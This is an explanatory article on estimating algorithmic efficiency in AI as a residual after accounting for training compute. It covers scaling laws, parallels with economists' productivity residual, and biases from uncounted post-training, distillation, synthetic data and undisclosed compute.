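# Measuring algorithmic efficiency as a residual, and the bias when new abilities are counted as efficiency

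## What algorithmic efficiency is and why it is estimated as a residual

In machine learning, algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's test score with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. AI systems improve partly because developers use more computation for each new model and partly because they get more out of each unit of computation, through better model designs, training procedures and data. Outsiders can count the computation, at least roughly, but they can seldom observe the improvement in methods. Most researchers therefore subtract the gain that extra computation would have produced on its own from the total gain in performance, and credit the rest to better methods. Economists, who have made the same calculation for national economies since the 1950s, call this remainder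 a residual.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts its training examples well. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports that training compute grew about ten-thousandfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and the leading language models of 2025. *Inference compute* is the compute the finished model uses each time somebody runs it on a task. A model that works on a problem for longer uses more inference compute and often does better, even without retraining.

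Researchers can measure performance with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, or with loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. According to Merali's summary, Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls predictably as compute, data and the number of parameters grow. The relationship is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. Researchers call fitted formulas of this kind scaling laws. With a scaling law, they can estimate how well a given set of methods would have done with more compute than anyone used with those methods, and the subtraction depends on that estimate.

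### From performance to efficiency

The method rests on one equation:

capability = f(A × T)

T is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and f is an increasing function that converts their product into performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also defines A as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability. Better data raises A, as better algorithms do, so one essayist in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" and thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer.

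The product A × T is *effective compute*, the amount of compute the older methods would have needed to do equally well. In a 2020 analysis of training efficiency, OpenAI compared this adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but describes it as a simplification that neglects many features of algorithmic progress.

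For a single pair of models, the equation is close to a definition, because some value of A makes it true as long as the older methods could have reached the new score at all. It becomes an empirical claim when a researcher applies the same A to other tasks, or assumes that a better method is worth the same multiple of compute in small training runs as in large ones.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and A comes out by subtraction:

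ln A = ln(effective compute) − ln T

Suppose models built with last year's methods gained 10 points on a test for every tenfold increase in training compute, and this year's model scores 10.8 points above last year's. With last year's methods, that gain would have taken 10^1.08 ≈ 12 times the compute, but the developer used only 4 times as much. The remaining factor is 12 ÷ 4 = 3, so efficiency has tripled. In natural logarithms, the residual is 2.485 − 1.386 = 1.099.

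The 3× is the 12× from a fitted curve divided by the 4× from a count of compute. Nobody in this example has looked at the new model's design or data. Any proportional error in either number therefore passes into the residual in full. The residual would be 2× if compute really grew 6×, or 6× if the old methods would really have needed 24× the compute to catch up.

In principle, someone could check this directly by training a model with last year's methods on 12× last year's compute and seeing whether it matches the new one. But that run would take three times the compute of the new model and produce a model its developer already knows how to build with less compute. Researchers have compared old and new methods side by side at much smaller scales, but no such measurement is available for the leading companies' own models. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside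 the labs first on their list of unknowns that more data could settle.

Merali's paper estimates a residual by simple subtraction. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, some unaided and the rest with one of 13 language models. Each year of model progress lowered the logarithm of the time they took by 0.083. In a separate regression on compute alone, the estimated reduction from a tenfold increase in training compute was 0.061. Compute was growing about sixfold a year, so its contribution was 0.048 a year. Subtracting this from 0.083 leaves 0.035, which Merali calls "the Solow residual of AI production", after the economist Robert Solow.

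That residual is measured in time saved. Dividing it by 0.061 converts it into compute and gives roughly 3.8× a year, but Merali does not take this step, and the data barely support it. The compute effect has a p-value of about 0.31, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the estimate of that effect is too high, the residual is too low by the same amount. Merali also says the residual includes users' own learning, which is not a property of the models.

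Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the conversion explicit. Their yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, here 50%. They assume nothing about f except that it is differentiable, and differentiating the equation gives:

growth of A = (growth of time horizon ÷ γ) − growth of T

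Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when compute rises 1% and methods stay the same. The estimate of γ, about 0.45, comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ widely in compute but hardly at all in method. At that value, doubling compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. The residual is 1.265 log points a year (growth in natural logarithms), or about 3.5× a year.

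The 95% interval on the 3.5× estimate runs from 0.667 to 3.614 log points, or about 2× to 37× a year, so its closeness to the 3.8× estimate is little reassurance. Because γ is well below one, dividing by it more than doubles any error in the measured horizon trend before the subtraction. Whitfill and his coauthors also warn that a slope from two model families may not hold for others.

### Converting between units

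Published rates of efficiency gain come in several units. A gain of 3× a year means that the compute needed for a given score falls by two thirds each year. This equals ln 3 = 1.10 log points a year, or log₁₀ 3 = 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. The halving time, in which the required compute falls by half, is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or about 7.6 months.

| Efficiency gain per year | Log points per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Halving time (months) |
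|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 0.52 | 0.23 | 16 |
| 2.5× | 0.92 | 0.40 | 9 |
| 2.8× | 1.04 | 0.45 | 8 |
| 3× | 1.10 | 0.48 | 7.6 |
| 3.5× | 1.25 | 0.54 | 6.6 |
| 10× | 2.30 | 1.00 | 3.6 |

These are all published rates. *GATE* lists earlier estimates of 16, 9 and roughly 8 months, while Cunningham and colleagues list 3×, 3.5× and 10× a year. The Epoch AI newsletter essay gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though its author says the guess might change from day to day.

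Log points are the safest unit for arithmetic because they add. Two years at 3× a year make 2.20 log points, which is 9×. Log points also give the correct share of progress that came from better methods. In the example, effective compute grew 12× and efficiency grew 3×, so better methods supplied 1.099 of the 2.485 log points, or 44%. Dividing 3 by 12 would wrongly give a quarter.

### The residual in economics

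The economists' version has the same form. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs taken together. Its growth rate, in the conventional definition that Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, adopt, is the growth of output minus the growth of inputs, with each input weighted by its share in the value of the total:

growth of productivity = growth of output − (labor's share × growth of labor) − (capital's share × growth of capital)

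The residual is named after Solow because of a paper he published in 1957. But *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* (Griliches, 1994) credits Solomon Fabricant with first stating, in 1954, that growth in labor and capital explains little of the growth in output.

Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, estimated productivity growth in the American economy between the decades 1869–78 and 1944–53. Net national product per head rose to 3.97 times its starting level. Hours worked per head fell by 6% while capital per head nearly tripled, and with labor given about three times the weight of capital, inputs per head rose only 14%. Dividing 3.97 by 1.14 gives 3.48, a rise in productivity of about 250%. Almost all of the gain in living standards was therefore attributed to productivity, the one term that had not been measured directly. Abramovitz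 found this sobering, and since economists knew little about what makes productivity rise, he took the result as "some sort of measure of our ignorance about the causes of economic growth".

He also showed how much the answer depends on the weights. With the 1870s as the base period, capital counts for more, inputs per head rise 44% instead of 14%, and the productivity gain drops to 175%, though he thought this calculation exaggerated the difference. He also suspected that the input figures were too low, because a count of hours doesn't reflect the shift to a workforce with fewer teenagers and old men, and the conventional measure of capital omits spending on education, health and research. Any output growth that came from these unmeasured inputs was counted as productivity growth.

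Jorgenson and Griliches hypothesized that if outputs and inputs were measured accurately, the growth of total factor productivity would be negligible. They added that relabeling the residual "Technical Progress" explains nothing. Edward Denison reached the opposite conclusion about postwar American growth. He had objected that if a worker or machine made more productive by new knowledge counts as a larger quantity of input, then knowledge disappears as a source of growth by definition. Jorgenson and Griliches replied that he had misread them and that their index counts only quantities. Denison's worry still matters because an analyst can shrink a residual either by measuring the inputs better or by broadening the definition of "input".

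In 1994 Griliches reported a consensus that measurement error may matter a good deal but cannot fully explain the residual. He also wrote that economists, by attributing the residual to technical change, had turned it, "perhaps inadvertently, from a gap in our understanding into an intellectual asset". Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, a history of the concept, still saw "ample scope for measurement error" in the residual and noted a separate complaint that the statistics miss improvements in product quality.

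Griliches illustrated that complaint with computer prices. Until 1986 the American national accounts treated the price of computers as constant, so a machine that did far more for the same money counted as the same output. Then the Bureau of Economic Analysis introduced a quality-adjusted price index, which fell by about 15% a year or more. That change in measurement alone accounted for about a third of the apparent recovery of manufacturing productivity in the 1980s. But the Bureau had not made a similar correction for semiconductors, which computer makers buy as an input, so its estimate of the computer industry's productivity growth was much too high.

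Estimates of algorithmic efficiency share this weakness. If a developer's training run was larger than outsiders believe, the missing compute appears as efficiency. Gains from letting a model work longer on each question also appear as efficiency, because the equation leaves out inference compute. The same happens when a benchmark score rises because the test questions leaked into the training data.

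In one respect the AI version is less reliable than the original. Economists take their weights from wages and returns on capital, which markets set and statisticians record, and they measure output in money. No market sets an exchange rate between test scores and compute, so researchers have to estimate one from a fitted scaling curve. Choosing a different test or curve will produce a different residual from the same models.

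### Old tasks for less compute, and tasks that were out of reach

A better method can do an old task with less compute. OpenAI tracked the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, a newer design reached that accuracy on the same set of photographs with 44 times less compute. This ratio is easy to interpret because the task and the target accuracy stayed fixed.

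A better method can also make a new task possible. AlexNet was such an advance, and OpenAI did not try to quantify it. OpenAI's analysis suggests that when a capability first appears, new algorithms may have reduced the resources needed from "totally infeasible" to "merely high", and that new capabilities probably account for a larger share of conceptual progress than later efficiency gains.

This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between a fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability and a rise in capability at fixed training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both ways, and both can describe the same shift in the curve. A model that scores higher with the same training compute may be doing something that older methods could have done with, say, 12 times as much. In that case, the 12× factor describes a training run that someone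 could have carried out. If the older methods would have leveled off below the new score regardless of compute, no such run or factor exists, but a fitted curve that keeps rising will still produce a factor.

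## Counting the compute, and what happens when inputs are left out

In the running example, the 3× residual came from dividing 12 by the 4× growth in compute. That growth is harder to measure than it seems, because developers now use compute on a model in half a dozen ways, some before its training starts and some after it ends, and published figures don't all cover the same ones.

### The ledger of inputs

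Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. It used to take nearly all training compute, with a share of 90–99% when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

Post-training is any further training the developer gives the model after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to good answers, is the part that has grown fast. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into generating the attempts, updating the model and running any model that grades the attempts. Developers seldom publish the total, but the coding-tool company Cursor reported in *Introducing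 Composer 1.5* that it used more compute for post-training than for pretraining the base model.

Developers also use compute for other models that help train the new one. The new model may learn to imitate answers from a larger "teacher" model, a process called distillation. Another model may write some of the training text, known as synthetic data. Reward models, which grade attempts during reinforcement learning, must also be trained. Most of a company's research compute goes to experiments and to models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

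A count of training compute leaves out two further inputs. One is inference compute, which has grown as models reason at length before they answer. The other is human work, such as doctors and programmers writing problems and example solutions for the training data.

The table compares two sets of rules for counting compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the methods used for Epoch AI's database of AI models. The European Commission (2025) wrote guidelines for companies that must report under the AI Act, and the right-hand column gives its rules for the most capable models.

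| Input | Counted in Epoch AI's database? | Counted under the EU guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, including that of a borrowed base model | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | Yes, but fine-tuning has its own column | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | No | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Usually not | No |
| Training reward models | No | No |
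| Exploratory experiments | No | No |
| Inference compute after release | No | No |
| Human-made data | No | No |

Leaving out the experiments is defensible, because algorithmic efficiency concerns the compute needed to train a model once somebody knows how, and experiments are how developers find out. The European Commission similarly exempts compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". This reasoning doesn't justify leaving out the teacher or the synthetic data, because a developer would need them again to repeat the training run.

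### When the omitted input grows

Suppose the true total is m times the compute that an analyst counted. Dividing the growth of effective compute by the growth of counted compute then gives:

measured residual = true residual × growth of m

In log points, the error is the growth of m, the ratio of total to counted compute, and it adds to the true figure. Suppose last year's model took 100 units of compute that the analyst counted and 10 that they didn't, and this year's took 400 and 260. Counted compute grew 4×, but total compute grew from 110 to 660, which is 6×. Effective compute grew 12× either way, so including the uncounted compute lowers the residual from 3× to 2×, or from 1.10 log points to 0.69. The uncounted compute had raised m from 1.1 to 1.65, and the analyst had mistaken that 1.5× increase for better methods.

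Leaving out part of the total doesn't bias the growth rate if that part stays a constant share. If the uncounted part had grown from 10 units to 40, the total would have grown 4×, the same as the counted part, and the residual would have been correct.

Inference compute follows a slightly different rule because it can't simply be added to training compute. It works more like a multiplier, making a given amount of training go further. If doubling inference compute improves performance as much as doubling training compute, leaving it out inflates the residual by its full growth. Otherwise, the residual is inflated by that growth times an exchange rate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has proposed one such rate, with reinforcement learning needing roughly 10,000 times more compute to match what 100 times more inference compute provides.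 At that rate, leaving out a doubling of inference compute has the same effect as leaving out a fourfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI replied that the data on this are thin, so the size of the correction can't be estimated reliably.

Post-training is the omission most likely to have distorted recent estimates. SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. If so, anyone who counts only pretraining compute would see no increase for 18 months and would attribute the entire performance gain in that period to efficiency.

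The size of that error depends on how much compute post-training uses. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts post-training at about 1% of pretraining compute as typical until late 2024. A hundredfold increase would make post-training equal to pretraining but only double total compute, so a residual that counts only pretraining would be about twice as high as it should be over the whole period. The error grows quickly once post-training exceeds pretraining. In 2025 Epoch AI cited post-training growth of about 10× every four months and judged that this could not last much more than a year, since post-training would by then take up most of the compute budget.

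It is also unclear how compute will eventually be split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of compute at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. If that share rises with scale, leaving it out of the compute count biases the estimated efficiency trend.

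Counting all post-training compute removes the part of the residual that came from leaving that compute out. Reasoning models still show a gain, because they improved by far more than they would have if the added training compute had been used for pretraining.

### Distillation and the missing teacher

In distillation, the missing input can be many times larger than the input that is counted. A student model learns to reproduce the probabilities its teacher assigns to every possible answer, which carry more information than the right answer alone.

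An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, reported that it had 40% fewer parameters and kept 97% of BERT's performance, scoring 77.0 against 79.5 on a standard set of nine language tests. Training took about 90 hours on eight graphics processors, or 720 processor-hours. Epoch AI has described this as 3% of the compute used to train BERT, but Sanh and colleagues compared it with another model, RoBERTa, which needed 1,024 processors for a day. DistilBERT used 2.9% as many processor-hours as RoBERTa.

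Neither percentage includes the teacher, BERT. Sanh and colleagues initialized the student with every second layer of the trained BERT. Starting from random weights instead lowered the average score by 3.7 points, and removing the teacher's probabilities from the training objective lowered it by 3.0. DistilBERT's performance therefore depends on BERT's training compute, which the 720 hours don't include.

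If a teacher model takes 100 units of compute to train and a student matches it with 3, an analyst who counts only the student's compute records a 33× gain in efficiency. But a developer who has no teacher needs 103 units to produce the student, slightly more than the teacher alone took. If ten different students share the teacher, the total is 13 units per student and the gain is about 7.7×. The measured gain therefore ranges from none to 33×, depending on how much of the teacher's compute is counted toward each student.

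*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) tested this trade-off with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training when the teacher already existed or had other uses, but only up to a level of student compute that rose with the student's size. When a teacher had to be trained for just one student, ordinary training used the compute better. With enough data or compute, ordinary training did at least as well in every case.

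A distilled student model trained with little compute is poor evidence that anyone could reach the frontier with little compute, because the most capable model has no better model to learn from. If developers have trained models only up to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, distillation reduces the compute needed to match those models but doesn't make higher capabilities reachable at 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit is not exact, because some students in the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues outperformed their teachers. But the compute needed to match existing models can fall very quickly while the compute needed to surpass them hardly changes, and a dataset that mixes students with frontier models will average the two trends.

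The teacher model may belong to a competitor. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. A count of MiniMax's own compute would leave out the compute used to train Claude.

Synthetic data raises the same difficulty in a milder form. Epoch AI estimates that generating text for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model. GPT-4o generated that text, and the estimate excludes the compute used to train GPT-4o. Under the EU guidelines, a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

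### Is most of the residual data?

Human-made data and better-chosen data can't be counted as compute, so the residual includes their whole contribution. The researcher Beren Millidge thinks they account for most of the residual. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge proposes splitting AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, and argues that forecasters who call everything except compute "algorithmic" misjudge what has been driving that progress.

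His main evidence is a comparison of two open models. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, yet performs far better. He attributes this almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test. He also notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from AI labs. He can name few recent changes to the algorithms themselves that had a massive effect, apart from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and a data-heavy stage between pretraining and post-training.

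The comparison of models is weaker than it looks because training on a larger dataset takes more compute. Part of Qwen3's advantage therefore counts as compute, not as part of the residual. The revenue figures show that labs value the data, but not how much compute it saved. Millidge admits that he presents no detailed evidence and that his case is "theoretically just vibes". Epoch AI's newsletter essay mostly agrees with him, but notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast efficiency gains.

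Millidge also suggested settling the matter by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, comes close to that. The experimenters chose a representative public training recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models from scratch on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

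The data gain is 2.48 log points and the recipe gain is 1.31, so data supplied about two thirds of the sum. But that sum is doubtful. Multiplying the two gains gives 44×, while the experimenters measured a joint gain of 1.57× a year when recipe and data both moved from 2019 to 2025 versions, which compounds to only 15×. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. That may hold for scores, but the compute multipliers clearly overlap, so 12× should not be read as data's share of a larger total gain.

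The experiment is still the best evidence for Millidge's view, but its main limit is scale. Its budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is a millionth of the 10²⁵ at which the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Small models can store little of their training data, so careful filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. The experimenters also suspect that newer model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small run can't show. However, they tested only public text, mostly different selections from the same crawl of the web, and left out synthetic data and expert-written material. Labs now spend the most effort on those kinds of data, so the test may also have understated the role of data.

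### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes comes at the same label from the other side, by asking what it contains. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts the improvements into five groups:

- Changes to the core learning algorithm, such as model architecture and the procedure for adjusting parameters. Beyond the adoption of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, he credits these with less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.
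- Techniques that let a model handle much longer texts. He thinks these matter a great deal but can't put a number on them.
- Tuning of software to particular hardware, which can give large savings but has a ceiling, since no chip can be more than fully used.
- Better data, including distillation.
- Changes that an efficiency figure doesn't really describe, such as training on human feedback, reasoning at length, and handling images as well as text.

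The items in the last group are new abilities, and they enter the residual anyway whenever they raise a score.

Byrnes warns that gains from hardware tuning can be counted twice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth about 4× a year. Byrnes imagines a company whose chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips, congestion between them cuts the rate to 40%, and its engineers work it back up to 60%. Someone inside the company may well call this a 1.5× gain in efficiency. An outsider who estimates compute by multiplying chips by hours by a 60% rate has already included that gain, so anyone who multiplies the published growth rates for compute and algorithmic efficiency counts it twice. Byrnes doesn't know whether Amodei's figure includes such cases, but he infers that it does because he can't otherwise make the total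 add up.

As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy put its training cost at $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a fall of roughly 600× in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, core algorithms 5, tuning 2.5 and data 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to be plausible, and many other sets would fit as well.

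The example is more useful for showing how the choice of unit changes the measured rate. A 600× fall in cost over seven years is about 2.5× a year. But if his split is right, only the algorithms and the data reduced the number of operations, by 40× together, or 1.7× a year. Treating the dollar figure as algorithmic efficiency would attribute gains from cheaper chips to better methods.

Byrnes wrote quickly and says he has no experience of training language models, so his sizes are informed guesses. His categories also overlap. Labs filter text with trained classifiers and generate it with other models, and one could fairly call either method an algorithm. The label doesn't change the size of the residual, but it does change what an analyst should expect next, because ideas are free to reuse, whereas expert-written data costs money every time. Millidge thinks it plausible, without firm figures,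 that labs' spending on data has been growing as fast as their spending on compute. If so, part of the residual is the return on another growing input, much as Jorgenson and Griliches suspected of the residual in economics.

### Estimating compute that nobody discloses

All of this assumes that training compute is known, but the figures for leading models since 2024 are mostly estimates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Developers' average score on a transparency index cited in the report fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps on compute. Disclosure is worse for reasoning models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, found that only the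 Chinese company DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or compute allocation.

Estimators fill the gaps in three ways. The one Epoch AI prefers is to count operations from the design of the model, using the approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. If the developer hasn't published those two numbers, an estimator can calculate the compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. That fraction is typically 30–50% in large runs, and the estimator has to assume a value if the developer doesn't report one.

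When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the model's score. This is circular in a study of efficiency. In the running example, an estimator using last year's curve would enter 12× in the compute column, and the residual would be 12 ÷ 12 = 1, indicating no progress. Epoch AI labels such entries and warns users to exclude them from any analysis of compute and benchmarks.

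Epoch AI also grades its entries by confidence. It expects that, nine times in ten, the true value will be within 3× of a "confident" figure, 10× of a "likely" one and about 31× of a "speculative" one, such as its figure for GPT-4.

Even compute estimates with the best grade, "confident", give only a rough comparison between two models. If their errors are independent, the ratio between two such estimates is accurate only to within about 4.7×. The 4× growth in the example could then be anything from 0.8× to 19×, and the residual anything from 0.6× to 14×. If the two models are six years apart, the same uncertainty comes to about 1.3× a year, and a dataset with many models reduces it further. Averaging doesn't remove an error that drifts over time, and such an error is likely as post-training grows and developers disclose less about it.

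### Checks for a compute column

A reader who has an estimate's dataset, or only its description of methods, can get a long way with a few checks:

- Write down which rows of the ledger the figures include, and whether that holds for the latest models as well as the earliest. A dataset that adds post-training halfway through will show a jump in compute that never happened.
- Pick the omitted input that has grown fastest. Guess its size relative to counted compute at the start and end of the period, work out how much m grew, and divide the residual by it. If a plausible guess halves the result, the headline rate is not robust.
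- Look for models built on someone else's base. Cursor trained Composer 2, for example, on top of the open model Kimi K2.5, as Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, explains, so its compute figure should include Kimi's pretraining.
- Remove distilled models and those trained largely on synthetic data, and see whether the rate changes. If it drops sharply, much of the estimate was measuring the cost of catching up.
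- Remove every model whose compute someone inferred from its benchmark scores.
- Check that the unit is operations, since figures in dollars or chip-hours mix in cheaper hardware and better tuning.
- Raise the compute of the newest models by the full width of their confidence grade, leave the older ones alone, and recalculate. This imitates the drift that secrecy would cause, and an estimate based on two or three recent models will often not survive it.

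## Holding the task fixed and measuring how much less compute it takes

An analyst who doesn't trust the fitted curve can do without it. The curve is there to convert a gain in performance into the compute that older methods would have needed, and if performance stays the same there is nothing to convert. Effective compute is then constant, and the growth of efficiency is just the fall in training compute:

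growth of A = −(growth of T), at an unchanged score

The procedure is short:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it that some model has already reached.
2. List every model that reaches the score, with its release date and training compute.
3. Keep the record-setters, meaning the first model on the list and each later one that needed less compute than all those before it.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. If log₁₀ of compute falls by b a year, efficiency grows by a factor of 10^b a year.

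The result is a rate of fixed-task efficiency.

### Two seven-year records

The procedure comes from OpenAI's 2020 analysis by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They fixed the score at AlexNet's 79.1% on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. AlexNet took 3.1 teraflop/s-days to train in 2012 (a teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for one day). GoogLeNet reached the same score with 0.71 in 2014, MobileNet with 0.28 in 2017 and EfficientNet with 0.069 in 2019, which gives the 44-fold saving. A least-squares line through these four and the two other record-setters falls by 0.53 log points a year, so efficiency improves 1.7× a year and the compute needed halves every 16 months.

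Hernandez and Brown found higher rates on other tasks, but over shorter periods. Translation from English to French took 61 times less compute after three years, or 3.9× a year. The game-playing program AlphaZero matched its predecessor at Go with 8 times less compute after one year. OpenAI's second system for the video game Dota 2 surpassed the original with 5 times less compute after three months, which would be 625× a year if that rate continued. Hernandez and Brown warned that they had few data points on few tasks and couldn't tell how far the rates would generalize. They also counted only the final training run. An automated search for a better design can reduce the compute used in that run while increasing the total used in development.

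Cunningham and colleagues give a record of similar length for language models. They estimate that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, and they attribute all of the fall to algorithmic progress. That averages 0.94 log points, or 2.5×, a year.

But training time also falls when chips get faster, when a developer uses more of them, or when engineers keep them busier, none of which reduces the number of operations. Cunningham and colleagues' definition doesn't specify fixed hardware, and their factor is close to the 600-fold fall in dollar cost that Karpathy's nanochat achieved over the same seven years, partly through cheaper hardware. If Byrnes's guess of a factor of 6 for hardware also applied here, algorithms, data and tuning would account for about 117×, or 2.0× a year. Removing his factor of 2.5 for tuning as well would leave 47×,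 or 1.7× a year. Without operation counts for both ends of the period, it is safer to treat 2.5× a year as an upper limit than as an estimate. Cunningham and colleagues call the measure simple, and note that a fuller account would cover what models can do with their training and how the gain varies with scale.

### Scher's lines through recent language models

GPT-2's loss and AlexNet's accuracy are easy targets by present standards, and the measured rates are much higher on harder ones. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, put the rate for 2023–2025 at 16× to 60× a year.

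Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database, keeping only the "confident" and "likely" estimates. For performance he used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. He then drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index:

| Index score reached | Record-setting models | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× |
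| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2.1× |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 5.7× |

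The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, which gives the 16× figure. For the other figure, Scher weighted each line by judgment, giving zero weight to lines for scores of 50 and above, and averaged the slopes. The weighted average is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

Most of the gap between the weighted mean and the median comes from the line at 45. Without it, the weighted mean would be about 25× and the median would still be 16×. That line starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week.

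A commenter on the post argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result. Both are widely thought to have made up for weak methods with a great deal of compute. If the first model at a given capability level used compute inefficiently, the line for that level starts too high, and later models seem to show rapid progress. Scher recalculated without the two models. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted mean fell to 44×. The commenter withdrew the claim but noted that this was still a large change from dropping two data points. The data also omit OpenAI's o1, which would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, plausibly with less compute, because there is no good public estimate of the compute it used.

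Errors in the compute figures are especially harmful here because the procedure selects the lowest figure at each score, so it usually discards overestimates and keeps underestimates. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200× because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of models. The median is also affected, rising to 70× if Scher includes every model with a compute estimate and falling to 13× if he includes only the "confident" ones.

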